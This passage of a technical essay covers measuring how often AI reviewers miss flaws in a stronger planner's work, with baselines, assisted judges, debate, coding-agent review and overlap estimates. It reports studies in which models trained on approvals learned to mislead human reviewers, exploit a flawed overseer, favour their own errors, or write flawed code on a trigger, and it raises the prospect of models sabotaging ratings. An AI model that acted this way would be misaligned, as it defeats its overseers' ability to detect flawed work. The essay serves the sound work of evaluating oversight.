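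A poor choice of *λ* can also make the estimate noisier than the experts' verdicts alone, and setting it to 1 in the running example would make it much noisier. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against adding every available model verdict in the belief that it can't hurt. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier verdicts do not influence which items the experts judge next. An evaluator who chooses items as the results come in needs one of the newer versions listed in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

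### Choosing between experts and outcomes

Experts are good value when flaws are common, because a few hundred verdicts will find many of them. When flaws are rare, outcomes are more useful because they cover every approval. Suppose 100 of 100,000 approvals are flawed, and half of those flaws cause a failure within the follow-up window. Experts who judge 3,000 approvals for $1.8 million will find about three flaws, while waiting will reveal about 50. If an expert takes eight hours to trace each failure at $150 an hour, the tracing costs $60,000. If each failure does $10,000 of harm, the 50 failures cost another $500,000, and waiting is still cheaper than hiring the experts. If each does $1 million of harm, the failures cost $50 million, and waiting is far more expensive.

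| Flaws among approvals | Harm from a failure | Feedback | Experts | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Any | Slow | Available | Experts, with a random sample of a few hundred |
| Common | Low | Fast | Scarce | Outcomes, with experts tracing a sample of failures |
| Rare | Low | Fast | Any | Outcomes for every approval |
| Rare | Moderate | Slow | Available | Both: two-stage expert checks now, outcomes later |
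| Any | Severe or irreversible | Any | Available | Experts before use, with outcomes as a check on the experts |
| Any | Severe or irreversible | Any | Unavailable | Neither; limit what the reviewer may approve |

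## Testing whether a planner's flaws gather where its reviewer is weak

In the illustrative case, the reviewer misses 20 of the planner's 100 flawed items. This reviewer might miss a fifth of the flaws in anyone's work. Or the planner may produce unusually many flaws of the kinds this reviewer overlooks, for instance because its developers trained it on the reviewer's approvals. In the second case, a different reviewer might do much better, and more training against this one could make the problem worse. The miss rate is 20% either way, so to distinguish the two cases, the evaluator needs to measure the reviewer's miss rate on flawed items from another source.

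### Two sources, one reviewer

The evaluator gives the same tasks to the planner and to a baseline source, such as people or the model before it was trained against this reviewer. The reviewer judges all the items shuffled together, without being told which source each came from. Held-out experts then give reference verdicts on items the reviewer approved and items it rejected from both sources, and the evaluator compares the reviewer's miss rates on the two sources. If the experts judge only a sample, it again has to be random so that the planner can't keep its flaws out of it.

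Suppose the reviewer misses 20 of the planner's 100 flawed items and 8 of the baseline's 100. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true gap could be anywhere from slight to very large. With only 50 flawed items from each source and the same miss rates, the interval would include zero.

The interval also assumes that the experts found every flaw. If they judged only 200 of the planner's 875 approvals, the planner's miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, as in the earlier sampling example. The low end equals the baseline's rate.

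An invented breakdown shows how such a gap can arise. Timing faults here are errors that appear only when two operations run at once.

| Illustrative figures | Timing faults | Other faults | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's miss rate, either source | 44% | 4% | |
| Planner's flawed items | 40 | 60 | 17.6 + 2.4 = 20 |
| Baseline's flawed items | 10 | 90 | 4.4 + 3.6 = 8 |

The reviewer catches each kind of fault at the same rate, whoever wrote the item. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the planner's faults are timing faults, which the reviewer often misses.

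The choice of baseline affects how a gap should be interpreted. People and AI models make different mistakes, so a gap between the planner and human authors doesn't show that training caused it. Comparing the planner with the earlier version of the model does test the effect of training, but that version is usually less capable and fails at easier tasks. A better baseline would be a copy of the model that received the same amount of training on accurate verdicts instead of the reviewer's, if the developers can afford to train one.

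### Matching on severity and subtlety

The planner's flaws may also be more or less severe than the baseline's. Experts can grade each flaw without knowing its source or the reviewer's verdict, and the evaluator can then compare miss rates within each grade.

Subtlety is harder to match, because the obvious sign of a subtle flaw is that reviewers miss it. In the table, timing faults are subtle for this reviewer. An evaluator who compared timing faults only with timing faults would find a 44% miss rate for both sources and wrongly conclude that the planner's flaws don't gather where the reviewer is weak. But if the evaluator doesn't match on subtlety, the gap in miss rates might exist just because the planner's flaws are hard for everyone to spot.

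A second reviewer of similar skill can help separate these cases. If the second reviewer also misses 20 of the planner's flaws and 8 of the baseline's, the planner's flaws are harder for both reviewers. If the second reviewer misses 9 and 8, the extra difficulty is mostly specific to the first. Comparing the two reviewers' gaps, 12 points and 1 point in the second example, takes more data than measuring a single gap. With 100 flawed items from each source, the 95% interval for the 11-point difference runs from about −1 to 23 if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

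### Human reviewers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment of this kind with human reviewers. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward meant to reflect human judgement.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reference verdicts came from people who had answered the questions without a time limit, and the reviewers were 35 people hired online who had three minutes per answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program. The reference verdicts came from an average of 34 tests per problem, and the reviewers were 10 students with Python experience who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Nobody told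 the reviewers which version of the model had produced an output.

For question answering, the researchers used one reward that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

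| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column shows the reviewers' miss rate, which rose by 18 to 24 points. The approval rate for all outputs, right or wrong, rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so additional training alone does not explain the higher miss rate.

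The programs suggest how the change came about. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. They were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on those tests. A flaw can become harder for a reviewer to find without becoming less severe. In one published example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, yet the reviewer's tests exposed only the earlier program.

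Later work questioned whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model, which scored the answers, had no access to the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but not check it. The original authors defend this lack of access as a way to simulate people who have no time to check a long text.

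Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model that could read whole passages. Accuracy then rose with the reward. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was lower but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not be the only cause of the original result. They did not retrain the models for the other two rows of the table or repeat the human reviews.

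The human verdicts are still valid measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues tested. They show that a model's errors can shift towards the ones its reviewers miss, but they are weak evidence about how often standard training causes this shift.

### A reviewer with a known flaw

Nobody has a complete list of human reviewers' weaknesses, so in another experiment researchers built overseers with known flaws and trained a small language model against them in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model saw a set of good words and a set of bad words and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it reached a bad word. The model's true score was the number of good words the program had guessed.

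One flawed overseer predicted this score but ignored one of the four bad words, so it could approve a clue that led straight to the ignored word. A reference overseer checked all four and computed the true score exactly. The reward during training was

overseer's score + *α* × (overseer's score − reference score),

where *α* sets how strongly training favours clues that the flawed overseer overrates. When *α* was zero, the model learned only to please the flawed overseer. In such runs the true score tended to level off while the overseer's score kept rising. Raising *α* to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words, but the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05. An evaluator with access only to the overseer's score would hardly have noticed.

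The researchers knew the flaw, so they could attribute the gap to it more confidently than anyone can with human reviewers. But the larger gap came from a reward designed to favour fooling the overseer, so it does not show how large a gap ordinary training would produce. The reference overseer also influenced the reward. That would disqualify a human expert as a held-out judge, but it did no harm here because the reference overseer's scores were exact.

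### Harder tasks and selection by approval

A planner's flaws may be hard to spot because its tasks were hard. Giving the planner and the baseline the same tasks does not fully prevent this, because a better planner fails mainly on the hardest ones. Suppose the planner fails on 100 hard tasks, while the baseline fails on the same 100 and on 200 easier ones. The reviewer misses 20% of flaws in the hard tasks and 2% in the easier ones, whoever made them. It then misses 20% of the planner's flaws but only 8% (24/300) of the baseline's.

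That is the same gap as before, but the planner's flaws are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the baseline's. Comparing only the tasks where both sources failed would give 20% for each. Wen and colleagues did this when they calculated how often reviewers approved wrong outputs. This restriction leaves fewer items to compare, and the result applies only to tasks hard enough that both sources fail.

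Flaws can also appear to gather where the reviewer is weak because the reviewer catches most of the others. In the breakdown by kind of fault, timing faults are only 10% of the baseline's flaws but 55% of its misses (4.4 of 8). An evaluator who studied only approved items would find timing faults heavily over-represented even if the planner had no particular tendency to produce them. To find out whether it does, the evaluator has to count the flaws in rejected items as well.

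Resubmission makes this selection stronger. Suppose the planner resubmits every rejected flawed item without fixing it, and the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw each time. After three attempts, the reviewer will have approved 49% of the flawed items. The comparison should therefore use only the first version submitted for each task.

### Less effort from a trusting reviewer

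A reviewer who trusts the planner may check its work less carefully, which raises the miss rate even if the flaws are easy to find. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) isolates this effect with an AI reviewer. An AI model drafted short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the companies' statements one line at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

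When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts. A wrong figure then got through in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%). Only 12 drafts contained an error, so the miss rate rose from 0% to 75% on the same flaws.

Given what it had been told, the reviewer's choice made sense. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, while skipping the check at an error rate of 3% loses an expected 18 minutes (3% of 600). Every review that opened a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the whole increase in misses came from reduced checking. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified helped little, and errors still got through in 17.5% of the briefs.

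The experiment shows that a large gap in miss rates can arise even when the flaws are the same. Because it used planted errors and one reviewer model with explicit costs, it does not measure how much a human reviewer would relax.

Even justified trust could have this effect. In a mathematical model that Lijo presents, a reviewer keeps checking until further checking costs more than it saves. As long as the planner makes enough errors for checking to be worthwhile, the reviewer lets through flaws in a fixed share of all items. With one set of costs, that share is 0.85%, so the reviewer would miss 8% of the flaws if 10.6% of a source's items were flawed, but 20% if only 4.2% were. The AI reviewer did not follow this model closely, because it nearly always checked either everything or nothing.

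Hiding the source of each item helps here too, unless style gives it away. The evaluator can also record effort, such as the time spent, files opened and tests run, or hold it constant by requiring the same checks on every item. Wen and colleagues' programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort is an unlikely explanation for those results. The evidence is weaker for question answering, where people used the full three minutes for both versions but may not have paid equal attention.

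### When the planner and the reviewer are both models

Two AI models may share weaknesses even if nobody trained one against the other. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers.

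Because every model judged answers from every source, the researchers could adjust for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each source's errors generally were. After these adjustments, the odds that a model would approve a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. For example, a model that approves 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models would approve between 78% and 93% of its own.

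Models may favour their own answers whether they are right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The models' preference for their own answers was on average 7 points stronger when the answers were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12. For two of the six models, the estimated preference was weaker when the answers were wrong, though the estimates for individual models were imprecise. General self-preference therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

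Another of their tests suggests a shared weakness. When a model had answered a question wrongly and tried it again without seeing its earlier answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer about 76% of the time. It found the correct answer only 8% of the time.

The same pattern occurs outside medicine. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models accepted more wrong answers from themselves, from models in the same family, and from unrelated models whose solutions resembled their own. Models that solved more problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer from other families. A team that upgrades its planner and reviewer to the same stronger model could therefore raise its miss rate.

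Choosing a reviewer from another developer may reduce the overlap but won't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more often between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. On one set of tests in that research, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. On a question with four options, two models choosing independently and at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a shared defect doesn't explain all of the excess.

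*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so task difficulty explains little of the trend. Both papers' figures come from models answering questions, and a model may fail to answer a question but still recognise a wrong answer to it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges and found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Its data could not separate shared training from other causes of these errors, such as unstated grading conventions.

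Song also tested whether a reviewer from another developer finds more errors. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the other model alone, so that model may have been the better reviewer. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether Claude tends to overlook its own mistakes.

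### Why gathering is not evidence of intent

If the gap persists after all these checks, the planner's flaws gather where the reviewer is weak, but this does not show that the planner was trying to get flawed work approved. The medical models were more likely to accept their own errors even without being told whose answers they were judging, and a model that misreads an image may misread it again when it checks the answer.

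Training on a reviewer's approvals can likewise favour flaws the reviewer misses, whether or not the model represents anything about the reviewer. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. Their results show how the outputs affected people's judgement, but not whether the model had any aim of its own.

They also tried to detect the behaviour from the model's internal activity. In an earlier study, a detector of this kind almost perfectly identified the flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared. On the models in the new experiment, a similar detector did little better than guessing. That could mean the models had no aim for it to detect, or the detector relied on the wrong signal.

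## Using AI help to build a stronger judge

The comparisons described so far needed a held-out expert who could tell flawed items from sound ones. Once a planner surpasses every available expert, the held-out expert may approve a plan only because they can't detect its flaw either. Delayed outcomes still reveal flaws that cause failures, if the evaluator can wait for them. For other flaws, the reference verdict has to come from people with AI help or from an AI system alone. The evaluator then needs evidence that this judge is better than the reviewer, because AI help can also mislead a judge.

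### How the help is meant to work

In *critique*, a model reads an item and lists what may be wrong with it. The judge can then decide whether each objection holds instead of searching the whole item. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques than they did unaided. Summaries are much easier to check than research or a large program, so the gain might be different for those.

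Debate adds competition by rewarding each of two models during training for convincing the judge, so each gains by exposing errors in the other's argument. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage.

Recchia and colleagues describe a case where this could fail, in which two models debate which word most likely comes next in an unfinished document. A model may pick the right word from statistical patterns it can't put into an argument. If another word is easier to defend, training will favour arguing for that one. The same problem could arise in any field where a model recognises patterns better than it can explain them, and a planner that surpasses the experts may well work in such fields.

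An evaluator can also break an item into parts small enough to check. A judge who can't assess a 50-page proof may be able to assess each of its lemmas. But some errors lie in how the parts fit together, and a sound step can look wrong when the judge can't see what came before it.

Developers can also train the planner to write work that is easier to check. In a *prover–verifier game*, training rewards one model for correct solutions and another for convincing wrong ones, while a weaker model learns to tell them apart. Recchia and colleagues report that this made solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check but modestly less accurate.

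Most experiments on these methods record only whether the judge's verdict was right. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error gets credit for catching the flaw, even though the same mistake would lead the judge to reject sound proofs. *FindTheFlaws* therefore provides difficult problems with solutions in which experts have marked the actual errors. Evaluators can also ask judges to state the defect they found and count a catch only if that defect is real.

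### The first sandwiching experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, a conversation with a chatbot. They gave five people multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school, university and professional subjects. Five others answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words from a collection called QuALITY. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

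| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who had the model's help did better than either unaided people or the model alone. The help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading questions. These shares are rough because the expert score on the exam questions, 90%, is an estimate of what a committee of experts might score, and the one on the reading questions, 93.5%, comes from people who read without a time limit.

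The experiment departed from the sandwiching design in two ways that could affect the result. No experts took part, because the researchers already had correct answers to score against. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback may not have helped much. Even so, Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback removed a central difficulty of real oversight, where people must judge without any answers when a method has become reliable enough to use.

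The results also leave out one of the five people in each group. Without help, one of them had scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the reading questions, both well above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, which is a reason to exclude them. Including them would have raised the averages for people alone to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the reading questions. Excluding them also makes it harder to see when the model's help fails to improve a judge, as Bowman and colleagues point out.

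The most useful result for counting misses is that even the most confident answers were sometimes wrong. The researchers combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions and 89 of the reading questions, but 19% of those exam answers and 12% of those reading answers were wrong. With the model's help, people's average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. An evaluator therefore can't treat an assisted judge's confidence as evidence that the verdict is right.

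### People and AI checking facts together

Recchia and colleagues summarise several later experiments that tested debate more directly. In these experiments, from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single model assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. With the same judge, accuracy also rose as the debaters became more capable. Much of this evidence comes from QuALITY questions where the debaters can read the whole story and the judge can't. The results may not hold when the debaters' advantage is greater skill rather than access to a text.

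*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studied a task closer to ordinary review. The researchers collected 1,918 sentences that Gemini models had written for users and asked whether each was accurate. High-quality human raters provided the reference verdicts. The judges were people recruited online, who had no particular skill in fact-checking, and an AI system that searched the web for evidence. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

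The AI system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people judged 75.1% correctly, and a majority vote among several people raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

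The researchers then gave separate groups of people different kinds of AI help with the low-confidence sentences. Showing people search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Those who saw this evidence were right more often when the AI system's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help), and did no worse when the verdict was wrong. With this help and majority voting, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

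Most other kinds of help failed. When people also saw the AI system's reasoning and verdicts, they followed it too readily. This made them more accurate when the system was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing people two opposing arguments, a one-turn debate, made no significant difference in either case, and they may have ignored the arguments. Neither side could answer the other, so this did not test a full debate.

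In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy, and showing people the AI system's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An evaluator who measured the benefit of AI help once and assumed it would last would therefore have overrated the assisted judge.

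According to the published figures, the best arrangement still left about 167 of the 1,918 verdicts wrong. About 124 of those errors were on sentences that the AI system had judged with higher confidence. The arrangement never sends these sentences to people, so detecting such errors would require checking a random sample of them, as in two-stage checking.

### Confirming an error and ruling out others

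OSVerify, the AI proof checker mentioned earlier, combines critique with breaking a solution into parts. One model splits the solution in two, and can split each part again. It looks for errors in the whole and in every part, always with access to the full solution. Another model receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or substantial. It judges each error several times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if any error is judged substantial enough times.

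Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. *AUROC* measures how well a judge's scores separate two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that, on First Proof solutions, the same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

The researchers used weak models for their benchmark tests and gave them no reference solutions, to imitate a judge facing problems it can't reliably solve. The table shows the share of flawed solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

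| Method, using the model gpt-oss-120b | Putnam competition problems | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for judging errors | 89.6% | 62.3% |

On the research problems, even the best version accepted nearly 40% of the flawed solutions. The figures may somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers set each method's rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. The First Proof set included only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit allowed one wrongful rejection. Adding more votes on whole solutions produced diminishing gains, so repeating the simpler method many times would not have closed the gap.

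The team used stronger models for its audits of research papers, including the eleven OpenAI preprints in which it reported errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes two other cases. Twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found an error and suggested repairs to the three places it affected. Three other AI reviews found no errors in another AI-assisted proof, but OSVerify then found one that broke the argument.

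These cases suggest that a structured search can find errors that ordinary AI review misses. However, Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, also helped to develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin constant proof, so this is not independent confirmation. The team also doesn't report how many false objections the tool raised in these audits, and a mathematician who has to dismiss many of them to find one real error may save little time.

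*To Err Is Human* measured how often a GPT-5 checker of published AI papers was right and how much it missed. The checker raised 316 objections to 60 papers, and the researchers themselves confirmed that 263 of them (83%) were real mistakes. To measure what it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found only 60% of these, though some were as simple as a wrong citation or a typo in a formula. A paper may therefore still contain several mistakes when the checker finds none.

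Earlier models did much worse on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's reports were correct. Newer models are probably better, but planted mistakes may also be easier to find than these errors, which the papers' authors and the journals' reviewers had missed.

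People can therefore often confirm a flaw that an AI judge has found, even when they could not have found it themselves. A failed test or a counterexample may take only minutes to check. But confirming that nothing else is wrong would require searching the whole item again.

Suppose an AI judge reads all 875 approvals in the illustrative case, flags 58% of the misses and wrongly flags 5% of the sound approvals. It then flags about 12 of the 20 misses and 43 sound approvals. People check these 55 approvals and confirm 12 misses. The evaluator now knows that at least 1.4% of the approvals are flawed, but still needs the judge's detection rate to estimate the total. The 12 confirmed misses imply about 21 in all if that rate is 58%, but 60 if it is 20%.

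Experts can measure that detection rate only if they can find the remaining flaws. Otherwise, the evaluator is left with the lower limit of 12 and the judge's detection rate on other tasks. Finding many errors, as in the FrontierMath audit, doesn't remove this uncertainty.

### Weak reviewers of strong coding agents

Software is easier to judge than most other kinds of work because a judge can run it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested how much this helps a weak AI reviewer check a stronger planner's work. The planner, GPT-5.4, had written patches for 154 issues in open-source Python projects. Of these patches, 101 failed the projects' official tests, mostly because they left out something the issue required.

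Such omissions are hard to see in a patch that otherwise looks sensible. One patch was supposed to make Django, a web framework, reject a setting unless it was true or false. It checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so Django still accepted 1. In an early test on nine patches with omissions, the smallest reviewer saw only the patches and accepted all nine.

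The researchers then organised the information for the reviewer by listing the changed code, the requirements and the things that might be missing, but did not run anything to check these notes. In a separate condition, they also gave the reviewer the official test results. The table shows the share of 90 defective patches each reviewer rejected, and then the share of 32 acceptable patches it wrongly rejected.

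| Reviewer | Organised notes only | With official test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70%, 75% | 98%, 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69%, 66% | 96%, 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43%, 44% | 91%, 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51%, 41% | 100%, 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28%, 19% | 90%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69%, 62% | 100%, 0% |

The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. With only the notes, all six reviewers could hardly tell acceptable patches from defective ones and rejected both about equally often. Test results improved both rejection rates for five of the six reviewers.

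However, the official tests also determined which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer who read that a patch had failed and rejected it was right by definition. Guo and colleagues therefore present the right-hand column as an upper limit. It shows that weak reviewers can mostly use a decisive check when they have one, but not that they would judge patches well where the tests are incomplete. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed such tests.

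In ordinary use, no official tests exist for a new issue, so the researchers built a review process that doesn't need them. It rejects a submission that changes no code or introduces an error that automatic analysis can detect. Otherwise, an AI model writes a test for the requested behaviour. The process keeps this test only if it fails on the original program, which guards against a test that would pass whether or not the patch worked. It runs the test on the patched program, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails. The smallest reviewer decides any remaining cases or marks them as uncertain.

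The process rejected 76% of the defective patches but also 66% of the acceptable ones when tested on 121 patches that the researchers had not used to design it. These rates and the number of uncertain cases imply that it accepted 19 patches, of which 15 (79%) were defective. Among all 121 patches, 74% were defective, so the process's approval was no evidence that a patch worked.

Most of the problems came from a lack of good checks. The automatic steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to the small reviewer, which made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. The written tests were also weak evidence. Rejecting a patch that failed one was correct 82% of the time, but accepting a patch that passed was correct only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejection but that one passed test can't establish that a patch is correct. The difference is partly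 due to the fact that about three quarters of the patches were already defective before testing.

The study suggests that evaluators should spend money on better checks before buying a larger judge. A larger model isn't necessarily a stronger judge. With the notes alone, the 235-billion-parameter model detected 28% of the defects, while the 8-billion-parameter model detected 70% but raised many more false alarms.

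### Whether the gains carry over

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. Researchers disagree about how much they reveal about tasks where nobody knows the answer.

The case for extending the results relies on trends. In *weak-to-strong* experiments, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's verdicts and compare it with the same model trained on correct ones. Studies of how oversight scales vary the abilities of the judge and the model it oversees. Guo and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) as an example. In both kinds of work, the experimenters know the right answers, so they can measure how well supervision works as the gap in ability widens. If supervision gets worse slowly and predictably, they can estimate how well it will work at a somewhat larger gap.

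Suppose an assisted judge detects 90% of one planner's flaws, 85% of a stronger planner's and 80% of an even stronger one's. If the planners' abilities are evenly spaced, a straight line through these illustrative figures predicts 75% for the next planner. If each figure is based on 100 flawed items, the 95% interval for that prediction is about 64% to 86%. If people then confirm flaws in 2% of the new planner's approvals, the estimated flawed share is between 2.3% and 3.1%, which would be precise enough for many decisions.

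The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the line continues, but the line could bend sharply once the judge no longer understands the objections. In measurements so far, judges became more accurate as debaters improved, but Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not hold on harder problems. The results for coding reviewers show that model size alone is a poor measure of the gap.

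Critics who doubt that the results carry over also object to the choice of tasks. Experiments need tasks with known answers, and these may resemble tasks in the model's training data. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had some training on the task they tested, while oversight matters most on tasks unlike anything in training.

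A planner may also behave differently on tasks where nobody can check its work. On checkable tasks, training penalises flaws directly. On the others, it rewards whatever the judge accepts, including flaws that the judge overlooks. Jain and colleagues also raise the possibility that future models could deliberately sabotage the rating process. If so, a detection rate measured on checkable tasks would overstate detection on the rest, and an AI judge might be unreliable in the same way.

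Debate experiments partly answer this objection. The experimenters assign one debater to argue for a wrong answer, so the judge faces misleading arguments even from a normally honest model. The experiments measure how well the judge resists those arguments, but a planner's own flaws on work that can't be checked may look quite different.

An evaluator could test whether the results carry over by predicting, before experts reveal their verdicts, the assisted judge's detection rate for a planner stronger than any used to fit the trend. Correct predictions for several planners and subjects would be better evidence than a good fit to old results. Delayed outcomes could extend the test to items that no expert could judge at the time, such as a proof that somebody later formalises or refutes. If the trend predicts a detection rate of 75% and 40 flaws come to light, the judge should have flagged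 about 30 of them, and the prediction would clearly have failed if it had flagged only 15. But flaws that come to light may be easier to detect than the rest, so even a successful prediction could overstate the judge's detection rate across all flaws.

A sudden drop in the judge's detection rate would support the sceptics, as would evidence that a planner does worse work when checking looks impossible. To test for the second, an evaluator could prepare equally difficult tasks with answers hidden from the planner. Half would come with tests or mention that experts will check the result, and the other half would appear to have no answer. Suppose the planner makes flawed items in 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, with 200 tasks in each. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Finding no difference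 would be weaker evidence that the planner behaves the same everywhere, because it might detect that the disguised tasks have answers.

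## Estimating misses when all judges are equals

If no judge stronger than the reviewer is available, the evaluator can collect verdicts from several judges of similar ability and use their pattern of agreement to estimate how many flaws remain unreported. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about how the judges' mistakes are related, and the verdicts alone are often not enough to test it.

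### Counting from overlap

Biologists use *capture–recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group is marked, the first group was probably about a quarter of the population.

Two judges who search the same items separately can estimate the number of flaws in the same way. Let *N* be the unknown number of flaws, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers that each judge finds, and *m* the number that both find. If the second judge is as likely to find a flaw that the first judge found as any other flaw, then

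*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

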